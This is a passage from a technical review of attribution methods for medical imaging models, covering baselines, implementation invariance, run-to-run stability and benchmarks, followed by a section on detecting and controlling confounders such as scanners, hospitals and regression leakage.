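Within one patient's map, the choice multiplies every voxel by the same number, so the pattern doesn't change. In a group average, it changes how much each patient counts. The factor is 0.25 for a patient with a probability of 50% and about 0.01 for one with 99%, so the first patient counts about 25 times as much. Rescaling each map before averaging removes this imbalance but makes each area's score depend on the rest of the map. Siegel and colleagues divided each map by its own 99th percentile, so a lower score near a patient's ventricles could also mean that another area scored higher.

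### When zero is a sign of disease

Many users of Integrated Gradients and DeepLift choose zero as the neutral baseline, but in medicine zero may itself be a finding. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of pressure in the oesophagus, which doctors record while a patient swallows. A wave of high pressure normally pushes the food down, but in some patients the wave is missing, so low pressure is the sign of disease.

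Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model's score for the disease is $3-0.05\,p$, where $p$ is the peak pressure, and that a patient has a pressure of 5. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients multiplies each input's weight by the input's difference from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the pressure's attribution is $-0.05\times(5-0)=-0.25$, so low pressure, the main sign of the disease, appears as slight evidence against it. With a healthy pressure of 80 as the baseline, the attribution is $-0.05\times(5-80)=+3.75$.

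Even "a baseline of zero" is ambiguous, because it can refer to voxel values before or after normalisation. In one pipeline, Siegel and colleagues subtracted 232.55 from every voxel and divided the result by 414.41. After this step, black has the value −0.56, and an image full of zeros is a uniform grey.

A heavily blurred record or random noise is no better, because it is unlike anything in the model's training data. Averaging over baselines drawn from the training data uses real records, but they come from people whose anatomy is unrelated to the patient's. Geiger and colleagues set three conditions for a good baseline: the model detects no evidence of the disease in it, it could be a real record, and it stays close to the patient's own record. They use a generative model to produce a healthy version of each record. On three medical datasets, these baselines gave more faithful and more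 clinically relevant maps than the standard ones.

They also prove that the choice of baseline $b$ limits the possible error. If $b^*$ is a perfect healthy version of the record, then under some assumptions

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x;b)-\mathrm{IG}(x;b^*)\|\le C\,\|b-b^*\|$$

where $C$ does not depend on $b$. A baseline closer to $b^*$ therefore has a lower maximum error, although it could still do worse in a particular case.

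A healthy baseline made by a generative model has the same weakness as a black one, because any feature that matches the baseline scores zero. If the model is given an X-ray of a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and it restores the lung but leaves the tube in place, the attribution map cannot mark the tube, even if the classifier relies on it. Healthy baselines are good for showing what is unusual about a patient, but they may hide the shortcuts a developer is looking for.

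Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad partly because it needs no baseline, but the lack of a baseline is also a drawback. In the oesophagus example, SmoothGrad gives the pressure a score of −0.05 for every patient, whether the reading is 5 or 80. The score is correct as a slope but doesn't show which reading is abnormal.

### Same function, different map

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ internally. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give such networks identical maps, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and exact SHAP values meet this requirement because they depend only on the function the network computes. LRP, DeepLift, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM can violate it because they also depend on the intermediate layers.

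Let $x_1$ measure the thinning of the cortex and $x_2$ the size of the ventricles, both non-negative. Network A outputs $x_1$ directly. Network B computes $h_1=x_1+x_2$ and $h_2=x_2$, then outputs $h_1-h_2$, which also equals $x_1$. For a patient with $x_1=x_2=1$, both networks output 1.

Excitation Backprop follows only positive contributions. In network A, it gives the whole relevance of 1 to the cortex. In network B, it gives all the relevance to $h_1$ and then splits it equally between the cortex and the ventricles, so the ventricles get 0.5 even though changing them would never change the output. The basic LRP rule also follows negative contributions. In network B, it gives $h_1$ a relevance of 2 and $h_2$ a relevance of −1. Passed back to the inputs, these add up to 1 for the cortex and 0 for the ventricles.

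Something like this may have happened with the multiple sclerosis patients. Input × Gradient (the basic LRP rule) and Excitation Backprop gave opposite results for the ventricles. If the network had learned to subtract the effect of enlarged ventricles, a rule that gives little or no weight to subtraction could make them look important. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the false positives that standard LRP produced in the tests with known answers.

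LRP software also often changes the network before computing the map, by merging a layer that rescales signals with its neighbour. This step, called canonization, leaves the predictions unchanged but can change the map. Siegel and colleagues used the Zennit library's default canonization for ResNet and a different one for DenseNet. Naming LRP in a paper is therefore not enough to let others repeat the calculation.

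The way a network is coded can even stop an attribution method from working. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient at each ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero. Programmers can write this step as a module or as a function call without affecting the predictions. Captum, the library that Siegel and colleagues used for guided backpropagation, changes the gradient only at modules, and its documentation warns about this. If a network uses only function calls for its ReLUs, the result is a plain gradient map labelled as guided backpropagation.

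SHAP rankings may also depend on a setting that is easy to miss. For models made of decision trees, the shap library can either treat unknown features as independent and draw them from background data, or use the number of training patients in each branch of the trees. Leaving out the background data selects the second option, which may rank correlated variables differently.

Researchers can catch many of these problems by recomputing a few maps in another library with the same settings and, for methods whose scores must add up to a known total, checking the sum. If the scores from Integrated Gradients do not sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, the software has taken too few steps along the path or contains an error.

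### Variation from run to run

Some methods give a different answer each time they run on the same model and the same patient. LIME fits its simple model to randomly altered copies of the record, and most versions of SHAP try only a random selection of feature combinations. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how much of the resulting ranking one can trust. They run the explanation 50 times and compare the distributions of the features' scores. Their distance $d$ is 0 if two distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$,

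$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If age scores 12 points on average and blood pressure 11, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then $d$ is 0.81. With a standard deviation of 2 it is only 0.33, and a single run would often put blood pressure first. Conti and colleagues report the largest $k$ for which every pair among the top $k$ features is at least a chosen distance apart.

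On a diabetes dataset, SHAP scores were practically identical from run to run. On heart disease data they overlapped, mostly among the less important features. LIME was generally less stable. Fixing the explanation's random seed makes a paper reproducible but hides this variation between runs. It is better to increase the number of samples until the ranking settles.

### Does the best method depend on the model?

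In their position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (July 2026), Elangovan and Ting argue that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. They used three networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes, and compared each network's attribution maps at two stages of training, before and after the main layers were free to change. They measured overlap by dividing the area that both maps highlight by the area that at least one highlights.

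| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with one method and DenseNet201 with the other. This reversal is weaker than it seems, partly because the averages give rare classes more weight. Tuberculosis accounts for over half of each figure, with only 141 of the 3,354 test images. The LayerCAM difference between the two leading networks was also only 0.019 in the paper's paired comparison, a negligible effect. The COVID-19 results are more convincing, because switching to Grad-CAM++ lowered InceptionV3's overlap from 0.72 to 0.40, while DenseNet201 stayed at about 0.82.

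Elangovan and Ting are right that a stability figure should be reported with the name of the attribution method. They also recommend choosing networks whose stability is similar under different methods, but that doesn't follow. Both methods are closely related to Grad-CAM, and the networks changed between the two stages, so a faithful map should have changed too.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, is broader. It covers 11 methods and three networks, and uses photographs and ten medical image datasets. The networks are ResNet-50, which is convolutional, ViT-Base, which is a transformer, and CLIP, which uses the same kind of transformer but was trained to match images with captions. The researchers ranked the methods on six measures, including insertion, deletion and sensitivity to small amounts of noise, and averaged the ranks.

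SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50 but second to last on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM ranked first on ViT-Base, and occlusion ranked first on CLIP. Rankings also varied with the type of image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 for photographs and 7.78 for CT images, where it was the worst of all the methods.

This is a good reason to distrust any general recommendation, including the one for SmoothGrad, which is based on results from convolutional networks. But the margins are often small. The average rank among 11 methods is 6, and the best methods on CT images with ResNet-50 averaged only 4.83. None of the six measures compares explanations with a known correct answer, so a method can move up the ranking by being stable even when it is wrong. Kowsar and colleagues also report that noise had no effect at all on occlusion maps for ResNet-50, which looks doubtful. They explain this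 by the fixed movement of the window, but the window moves the same way on the other two networks, where noise had a substantial effect.

### Compression, contrast and deliberate manipulation

Hospitals compress images and use scanners with different contrast. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues) tests how such changes affect attribution maps from eight networks. ResNet-50 classified 91% of the original skin lesion images correctly. The last two columns give the structural similarity between the maps before and after each change.

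| Change to the image | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 90% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Reduced contrast is the clearest test because it hardly affected accuracy. The other two changes must also have altered many predictions, and a faithful map should change when the prediction does.

The SmoothGrad column is suspiciously constant. SmoothGrad adds random noise of its own, so two maps of the same unaltered image also differ, which may explain much of the gap between 0.61 and 1. Computing the map twice on the original image would show how much. Grad-CAM++ benefits from its coarse grid, which makes any two maps look smoother and more alike. When stability was measured by the pixel-by-pixel distance between maps, SmoothGrad was usually more stable than Grad-CAM++.

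Someone can also deliberately change the map without changing the prediction, by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. Repetto and colleagues tried this on 100 images per method. For ResNet-50 and skin lesions, the similarity fell to 0.29 for plain gradient maps. For SmoothGrad it was 0.62, the same as with reduced contrast, so the manipulation may have added little to the method's own randomness. Most hospitals have no reason to expect such an attack. It matters more in an audit, where a developer could supply altered images that produce reassuring maps even though the model relies on something irrelevant. An auditor should therefore choose the images and compute the maps independently.

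### Whether agreement is evidence

Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence when the methods tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a method highlights the hippocampus in 90% of cases where the network uses it and in 30% of cases where it doesn't. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a map that highlights the hippocampus raises the probability that the network uses it from 50% to 75%. If a second method with the same error rates and independent errors also highlights it, the probability rises to 90%. If the second method always makes the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 75%.

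Attribution methods are rarely independent. In the multiple sclerosis example, four methods gave the ventricles more importance in patients and three gave them less. Three of the first four share a source of error, because Excitation Backprop is a form of LRP and guided backpropagation also discards negative values. SmoothGrad and Input × Gradient both start from the gradient. Agreement between an occlusion test and a gradient method would be stronger evidence, though both can still assign importance to suppressor variables.

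When attribution methods disagree, at least one interpretation needs correcting, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Averaging the maps is a poor solution. In this example, the opposite results for the ventricles could cancel, leaving a map that suggests no difference between patients and controls, which neither group of methods found. It is better to test the disputed claim on the network itself, for example by editing scans so that the ventricles are slightly smaller and checking whether the predicted age falls more in patients or in controls. The edits have to look realistic, but they test the network's response directly, which another attribution map would not.

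### What to fix in advance and what to report

Four possible layers, three smoothing widths and five thresholds give 60 versions of a Grad-CAM map. A team that looks at all of them can usually find one that agrees with the medical literature. The team should therefore choose the method and settings by testing them on tasks with known answers, using the same architecture, and record the choice in a plan before computing any map for the clinical model. The plan should also name a second method from a different family and a few alternative settings.

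A report that others can repeat then includes:

- the claim that the map should support, and the exact output it explains
- the method, with its layer, propagation rule, noise level and number of samples or steps
- the baseline, with its values before and after normalization
- the software library and version, and any change to the network's structure
- the treatment of negative scores, the smoothing, the scaling and the threshold
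- the variation between repeated runs on the same image
- the results of the second method and the alternative settings, including those that contradict the main map

If two attribution methods disagree about a region and no direct test resolves the disagreement, the paper should show both maps and make no claim about that region.

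## Finding and controlling confounders

An attribution map can pass every check described so far and still describe a model that recognizes the hospital instead of the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a signal that predicts the diagnosis in the available data but isn't reliably connected to the disease. Testing on more data of the same kind doesn't expose the shortcut, because the signal predicts the diagnosis there too.

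Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and a disease appears in 80% of the X-rays from hospital A and 20% of those from hospital B. A model that can only tell the hospitals apart does best by labelling every X-ray from A as diseased and every X-ray from B as healthy. It labels 800 X-rays from each hospital correctly, so its accuracy is 80%, although it has learned nothing about the disease.

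The data are already balanced overall, with 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy cases, so the classes have to be balanced within each hospital. On a test set where half the X-rays from each hospital show the disease, the same model scores 50%, which is no better than guessing. Separate results for each hospital also reveal the confounding, since the model finds every diseased case at A and none at B.

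The phi coefficient measures how strongly hospital and disease go together. With $n_{A+}$ for the number of diseased cases at hospital A, and so on,

$$\varphi=\frac{n_{A+}\,n_{B-}-n_{A-}\,n_{B+}}{\sqrt{n_A\,n_B\,n_+\,n_-}}$$

It is 0 if the disease is equally common at both hospitals and 1 or −1 if the hospital determines the diagnosis. In the example it is 0.6.

### How a confounder gets into the data

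Some confounders are easy to see. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes a pneumonia model that inferred the hospital from the left and right markers on X-rays, and a skin cancer system that responded to the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin. Models for pneumothorax relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Such a model does well on patients already under treatment but may miss those who still need a diagnosis.

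Some confounders are invisible to a human reader. Networks can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find hard to do. A network can therefore use sex as a shortcut whenever a disease is more common in one sex in the training data.

Two scanners of the same model can leave different traces in their images. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. Their four devices were all of one type but differed in noise, laser energy and defective sensors. After the researchers corrected the visible artifacts in images of 295 people, taken with two of the devices, a network could still identify the device perfectly from the whole image. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 from patches of 3 by 3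 millimetres, about 1% of the image.

They then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs, and varied how strongly device and disease were correlated in the training data. At a phi of 0.25 in either direction, the networks already differed between devices in how well they recognized patients and healthy people. With two equally large hospitals, each using a different device, that would correspond to 62.5% diseased cases at one and 37.5% at the other, a gap that few researchers would worry about. At a phi of 1 or −1, the predictions depended on the device alone. Bender and colleagues suggest that the networks were so susceptible because the disease was much harder to recognize (an AUROC of about 0.77) than the device.

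The two devices were different versions of the same model, so part of the effect may come from the version. The warning still holds, and it also applies to studies with a single scanner. If a hospital scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers a year later, an AI model can separate the two groups by differences in the scans caused by sensor wear or a software update.

### What a map can expose

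A map is most useful for finding a confounder that occupies its own region of the image. DeGrave examined networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many research groups had taken their positive images from publications and websites, and their negative images from a single American hospital. Every systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave trained networks on data collected the same way, and they reached an AUROC of 0.99 on new images from the same collections but 0.76 on images from elsewhere.

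Attribution maps of these networks often highlighted the left and right markers, the image corners and the shoulders. Several groups with similar data had published only one to three maps each and reported no shortcut. DeGrave therefore recommends examining maps from a large sample of patients, which takes a lot of work but makes it harder to miss a pattern or to pick reassuring examples.

The highlighting only suggested that the network relied on the markers, so DeGrave replaced the marker in a negative X-ray with one from a positive X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The opposite swap had less effect in practice, because the positive X-ray's probability was still about 99%. As a control, DeGrave swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and fewer than 1% changed the output as much as the markers did.

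In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested more systematically whether explanations reveal a shortcut. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and added one of three artifacts to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images: a hospital tag in the corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area covering the lower part of the image. They then compared five attribution methods, applied to a standard network, with Attri-Net, which makes its prediction directly from its own maps.

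The researchers scored each method by how much of the artifact lay among the top 10% of pixels in the map. They also checked whether the map changed when they added the artifact and the prediction flipped. SHAP and Attri-Net did best overall. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but poor at finding the bright lines, probably because it scores whole patches of the image, and a small tag fits into a patch better than a long thin line does. Guided backpropagation gave the artifact about the same importance whether or not the network had learned to rely on it.

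These results don't show that SHAP will find an unknown confounder. Sun and colleagues knew where to look, and each artifact occupied its own pixels. They also scored only images in which the artifact flipped the prediction, yet treated zero as the ideal score for networks trained without the artifact. If adding a tag flips the diagnosis, the tag affects the network, so a faithful map should mark it.

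Studies of planted confounders have long disagreed about whether explanation methods reveal them. Sun and colleagues cite one study by Adebayo and colleagues in which many methods revealed suspicious backgrounds in photographs of birds and dogs, and another in which four gradient-based methods failed to reveal shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees. In a more recent experiment by Clark and colleagues, methods highlighted a watermark just as strongly when it was useless for the prediction as when it was useful. A highlighted tag is therefore a good reason to test whether the model relies on it, as DeGrave did with the markers, but is not yet evidence of a shortcut.

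### What a map cannot separate

Ageing and Alzheimer's disease both shrink the hippocampus. If the patients in a study are older than the healthy people, a network may learn to recognize age instead of the disease, and its attribution map will highlight the same voxels in either case. Better attribution methods can't solve this, because the map shows only where the information is. Comparing patients with healthy people of the same age can separate the effects of age and disease.

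Diffuse confounders, such as the patient's sex, are also difficult to test because they can't be cut out of one X-ray and pasted into another, as a marker can. DeGrave's networks learned to predict both sex and the direction of the X-ray beam with an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher, even on images from other hospitals. Both were related to COVID-19 in the data, so DeGrave considers it likely that the COVID-19 networks used them. But showing that a network can learn a signal is weaker evidence than showing that changing the signal changes the output.

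Scanner noise may be recognizable in a map, but mainly when there is something to compare the map with. Bender and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM-type maps over a balanced test set. Networks trained on data with no link between device and disease focused on the central tissue. As the link grew stronger, the maps shifted towards deep, noisy tissue and the area above the skin. When the link was strongest, an arc appeared that matched a known noise pattern. The researchers could compare these maps with those of a network trained on balanced data, and they knew what the noise looked like. A hospital with a single map from a moderately biased network has neither advantage and might interpret a highlight deep in the tissue as a sign of disease.

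### Turning a map into a claim that can fail

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Explainable to Explained AI* that a heatmap is a measurement and not yet an explanation. They define an explanation as a statement in words that predicts what the model will do with new images. For example, "the model uses the marker" becomes testable when restated as "replacing this marker will raise the output more than replacing a random patch of the same size".

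They applied the idea to a network that predicts the survival of people with colorectal cancer from microscope slides, where a higher score means a worse outlook. Earlier analyses suggested that the network gives higher scores to tumours that are aggressive or invade fatty tissue, and lower scores to well-organized tissue and areas with many immune cells. The researchers moved a small window across the slides so that one feature at a time came into view. When fat cells among the tumour cells entered the window, the score rose, as predicted. But it also rose in examples where healthy glands or immune cells appeared, which contradicts the explanation. The glands often received high scores, while the immune cells had no consistent effect.

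This is a quick way to find counterexamples, and it uses real tissue instead of black patches. However, whenever something enters the window, something else leaves it, so a change in score could be due to either or both.

Schirris and colleagues also tested explanations without a pathologist. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, a description of each image and an explanation, and asked it to predict the network's score. On 132 image patches, the detailed explanation achieved an AUROC of 0.62. A simple rule, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, also achieved 0.62, while an irrelevant explanation about cows and camels achieved 0.55. The experiment supports the general direction of the explanation but not its details. The same test could compare this explanation with one based on a confounder, such as staining or the hospital.

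### Audits with generated images

Swapping patches can only test a suspected confounder that occupies a specific part of the image. A generative model can change the whole image, including its lighting, texture and contrast, so its changes can suggest shortcuts that nobody had thought of. DeGrave trained such a model to make COVID-negative X-rays look as if they came from the positive collection, and vice versa. The model changed the lungs in ways consistent with the disease, but it also changed the markers and the brightness of the image borders.

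The generator had learned the differences between the two collections without access to the COVID-19 networks. When DeGrave gave these networks the altered images, their diagnoses reliably changed. The alterations therefore included most of what the networks used, but probably also some differences that they did not use. Because the generator changes many things at once, researchers still have to test each suspected confounder separately.

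*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, examines classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. (An earlier version was titled *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*.) A generative model produces counterfactuals, which are versions of a skin image altered to receive a different prediction, and dermatologists interpret the differences. The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists also use and partly on irrelevant ones, such as artifacts from taking the picture.

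Doctors are useful here because they can name a change and judge whether it is related to the disease. But a generator may alter two features together because they usually occur together, even if the classifier uses only one of them. Better image quality doesn't remove this problem. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, experts found that retinal counterfactuals looked realistic when generated by a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator. Realism makes it less likely that a classifier responds to obvious editing errors, but it doesn't show which of several changes altered the prediction.

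### Matching and balancing

The best time to control a confounder is before collecting the data. DeGrave compared two training sets for COVID-19. In the smaller one, positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals and the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images, but networks trained on it reached an AUROC of 0.80 on outside data, compared with 0.70 for the larger set. Their maps also highlighted the lungs more, though some highlights remained in suspicious places.

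If the data already exist, a team can match each patient with a healthy person of the same age and sex from the same scanner, as Leonardsen and colleagues did for their dementia networks. Matching requires no assumptions about how age or the scanner changes an image, and it handles effects in every voxel at once. Readers can check the result in a simple table. However, matching discards data, and it fails completely if all patients come from one scanner and all healthy people from another.

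Stratifying means dividing the data into groups that share the same value of the confounder, such as the hospital, and balancing or analysing each group separately. In the two-hospital example, keeping 200 diseased and 200 healthy cases from each hospital leaves 800 of the 2,000 images. Bender and colleagues balanced their data this way and their networks showed no notable differences between devices, but they warn that smaller training sets can make predictions noisier.

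Weighting the images wastes less. At hospital A, each diseased case gets a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and each healthy case a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$, and the reverse applies at B. By the usual formula for effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

the weighted data are worth about 1,280 equally weighted images instead of 800. The catch is that a large network that fits every training image perfectly may respond little to the weights.

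Balancing can also mislead if the team discards the wrong cases. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) warn in *Confound-leakage* that stratification may remove the hardest cases to classify, which makes test results look better than they are.

Removing only the visible confounder is unreliable. DeGrave cropped the X-rays to cut off the markers and retrained the networks, but the networks did no better on outside data, probably because the images contained many other shortcuts that they could use instead.

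### Regression and how it can leak

When a study has too few people to match, researchers often use regression. For each feature $x$, they estimate how it changes with the confounder $c$ and keep the remainder:

$$x' = x-(\hat\alpha+\hat\beta c)$$

This linear adjustment keeps every patient and works for continuous confounders such as age. It suits measurements like regional brain volumes better than raw images, where a confounder may change shapes and textures nonlinearly. The team has to estimate $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ from the training patients only, or information from the test set will enter the model.

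Even when done correctly, regression can add information about a confounder to the features instead of removing it. If depression is the confounder, a symptom that 42% of people with depression have and 40% of people without it have carries almost no information about depression. When a confounder has two values, regression subtracts each group's average from the feature. With the symptom coded as 1 or 0, people with depression then have a value of 0.58 or −0.42 and people without it have 0.60 or −0.40, so this one number is enough to tell who has depression.

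A linear model can't use this pattern, because the groups alternate as the values rise (−0.42, −0.40, 0.58, 0.60). A decision tree can separate the groups perfectly with three cut-offs. If depression is related to the diagnosis, the tree can use depression to predict the diagnosis.

Hamdan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the most extreme confounder, the diagnosis itself. Removing it from the features should leave little information for predicting the diagnosis, but a decision tree using two features from a heart disease dataset improved from an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.99 and shrank from 117 nodes to 5. Features with many decimal places can also leak if their distributions are skewed, because subtracting the average can shift one group's values into a gap between the other group's values. In simulations, the risk grew with the number of features.

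Their clinical example used speech recordings to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 after the researchers used regression to adjust for age, sex, education and a depression score. To find out why, they shuffled each feature among the participants, which destroyed any real relationship between speech and ADHD. Adjusting the shuffled features for the depression score alone still produced an AUROC of 0.84. Most of the apparent success therefore came from information about depression that the adjustment had leaked into the features, because depression was strongly related to ADHD in these data.

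Leakage also makes the explanation misleading. The ten most important features were completely different before and after removing the depression score. A developer might have presented the new list as speech signs of ADHD, independent of depression, when it mainly showed which features leaked the most.

An improvement after adjustment is therefore a reason to investigate. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, removing the effects of sex, age and education slightly improved predictions of test performance from speech, and the researchers concluded that the adjustment had caused leakage. But removing a confounder can also improve performance by uncovering a real signal. The shuffled-feature check helps to distinguish the two, although Hamdan and colleagues found that it can miss leakage that depends on how a feature is distributed within each confounder group.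 Shuffling within those groups preserves the distributions, and this revealed the leakage in their simulation.

### When adjustment removes the disease

Regression can also remove the signal under study. Suppose ageing reduces hippocampal volume by 0.5 points a year and a disease reduces it by another 10 points. Patients are 80 years old on average and healthy people 70, the groups are equally large, and the standard deviation of age within each group is 5 years.

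The patients' average volume is 15 points lower, 5 because of age and 10 because of the disease. A regression on everyone together doesn't know who is ill, so it attributes part of the disease effect to age. It estimates a loss of 1 point a year, twice the true rate:

$$\hat\beta=-0.5-10\times\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D,\text{age})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{age})}=-0.5-10\times\frac{2.5}{50}=-1$$

Here $D$ is 1 for patients and 0 for healthy people. The adjustment for the ten-year age gap then removes 10 points instead of 5, which leaves a difference of only 5 points, half of the disease effect. A map of the retrained model may no longer highlight the hippocampus.

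Estimating the age effect from healthy people alone gives the correct rate of 0.5 and preserves the full 10 points. This requires healthy people across the patients' age range and doesn't prevent leakage. In Hamdan and colleagues' ADHD data, the version based on healthy people still reached an AUROC of 0.79 with shuffled features.

Some variables should not be adjusted for. If a disease causes weight loss, adjusting for weight also removes part of the effect of the disease. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, criticize the habit of regressing out every available variable on the assumption that more adjustment can't hurt. They recommend measuring how each choice changes the bias. This is good advice, but before adjusting for a variable, a team should also be able to explain why the variable affects the data and say whether the disease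 could have caused it.

### Training against the confounder and testing elsewhere

For images, developers can control for confounders during training. In adversarial training, they train a second network to predict the scanner from the first network's internal signals. They train the first network to diagnose the disease while making the second network's predictions fail. This can remove diffuse traces of the scanner that no one could cut out or describe with a formula, and developers don't have to discard any images.

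It can also penalize a good model. In the two-hospital example, a perfect disease detector labels 80% of the X-rays from A and 20% of those from B as diseased, so someone could use its output to guess the hospital correctly 80% of the time. If the model is trained so that nothing reveals the hospital, it has to become worse at detecting the disease. A better requirement is that nothing reveal the hospital among people with the same diagnosis. If every patient comes from one hospital and every healthy person from the other, the approach can't work, because the data contain no example that separates the disease from the hospital.

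Testing at a new site can catch shortcuts that nobody has named or recorded, although it doesn't remove the confounder. In the COVID-19 study, for example, performance fell from 0.99 to 0.76. A fall can have other causes, so DeGrave checked whether different definitions of a positive case were responsible and found that the gap remained.

A good result at a new site does not rule out confounding. In both of DeGrave's collections, COVID-19 was more common among men, and patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in a similar way. A network could therefore rely on sex or position and still do well at the second site.

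Developers can also rearrange existing data. Bender and colleagues assembled test sets with different phi values from the same pool of people. A network trained with a phi of −0.5 did well only when the test set had a link at least as strong in the same direction, while a network trained on balanced data performed about equally well on all the test sets. This test takes little work and shows how much of the accuracy depends on the shortcut, but it requires a record of the confounder and enough cases in each combination of device and disease.

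### Can the maps predict the confounder?

After controlling a confounder such as the scanner, a team can check whether the attribution maps still contain traces of it. The team computes maps for test patients, trains a simple classifier to predict the scanner from them, and evaluates it on other patients. The classifier should compare only people with the same diagnosis, since maps of sick and healthy people may differ because of the disease. Repeating the analysis with shuffled scanner labels shows what accuracy to expect by chance.

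A classifier may identify the scanner from explanation maps with high accuracy even if the model being explained doesn't use scanner differences. Methods such as Input × Gradient multiply the gradient by the scan, so the map contains the scanner's noise wherever the gradient isn't zero. If a classifier can identify the scanner equally well from the maps of a network with random weights, the scanner information probably comes from the images.

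Low accuracy on this test doesn't prove that the model ignores the scanner, either. A linear model has the same gradient map for every patient, so no classifier could predict the scanner from it, even if the model did nothing but recognize the scanner. The test works best for finding suspicious regions, which the team can then edit or mask.

The same caution applies to a network's internal layers. Even in networks trained on balanced data, Bender and colleagues found clear traces of the device in the early layers, but the traces did not noticeably affect the final predictions.

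### Do the predictions still depend on the confounder?

A more direct test leaves out the map and examines the model's output. A simple correlation between predictions and hospital is not enough, because a perfect detector would also show one if the disease is more common at one hospital. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, therefore asks whether the predictions depend on the confounder among people with the same true diagnosis. With $\hat y$ for the prediction, $c$ for the confounder and $y$ for the diagnosis, the null hypothesis of the partial confounder test is

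$$\hat y \perp c \mid y$$

that is, once the diagnosis is known, the confounder gives no further information about the prediction. The test works as follows.

1. Estimate how the confounder is distributed for each value of the diagnosis.
2. Shuffle the confounder many times in a way that preserves this relationship.
3. Measure how strongly the predictions are related to the real confounder and to each shuffled copy.
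4. The p-value is the share of copies with a relationship at least as strong as the real one.

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this is roughly the same as shuffling the hospital labels separately among the sick and the healthy. The model that only recognizes the hospital fails because, among sick people, it labels everyone from A as diseased and everyone from B as healthy. A perfect detector passes because it gives all sick people the same result. The test needs no retraining and works with any type of model.

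Spisak applied it to models that detect autism from brain activity scans of 866 people, collected at several centres. The table compares the unadjusted model with models adjusted using regression or ComBat, a method designed to remove differences between batches or centres. The middle columns show how much of the variation in the predictions each variable accounts for.

| Adjustment for centre | Related to centre | Related to diagnosis | p-value for remaining bias |
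|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 12.6% | below 0.0001 |
| Regression | 0.4% | 17.9% | 1.0 |
| ComBat | 5.0% | 17.0% | 0.009 |

ComBat reduced the bias but left a detectable amount, so running a standard correction doesn't guarantee that the bias is gone. The p-value of 1.0 after regression means that practically every shuffled copy was more closely related to the predictions than the real centres were. The regression may therefore have removed more than the bias, including differences between centres that reflected how common autism was at each.

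A large p-value is reassuring only if the study includes enough people. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 people, the test detected a confounder that accounted for about 4% of the variation in predictions at least 94% of the time. With 50 people, the minimum detection rate was only about 50%, even for a confounder that accounted for 12% of the variation.

Spisak also describes a full confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that the confounder completely explains the predictions. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a study of UK Biobank data, uses both the partial and full tests. A small p-value is desirable in the full test because it means that the model has learned something beyond the confounder, but in the partial test it means that the confounder biases the model. A model can easily have small p-values in both tests, in which case it detects the disease but is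 also biased.

The partial test can wrongly indicate confounding if the diagnosis is too coarse. When hospital A treats more advanced cases than hospital B, a good model will give hospital A's patients higher scores, even though patients at both hospitals have the same label. Using a measure of severity instead of a yes-or-no diagnosis reduces this problem. The test also covers only recorded confounders, so a team that didn't record which scanner it used can't test for the scanner's effect afterwards.

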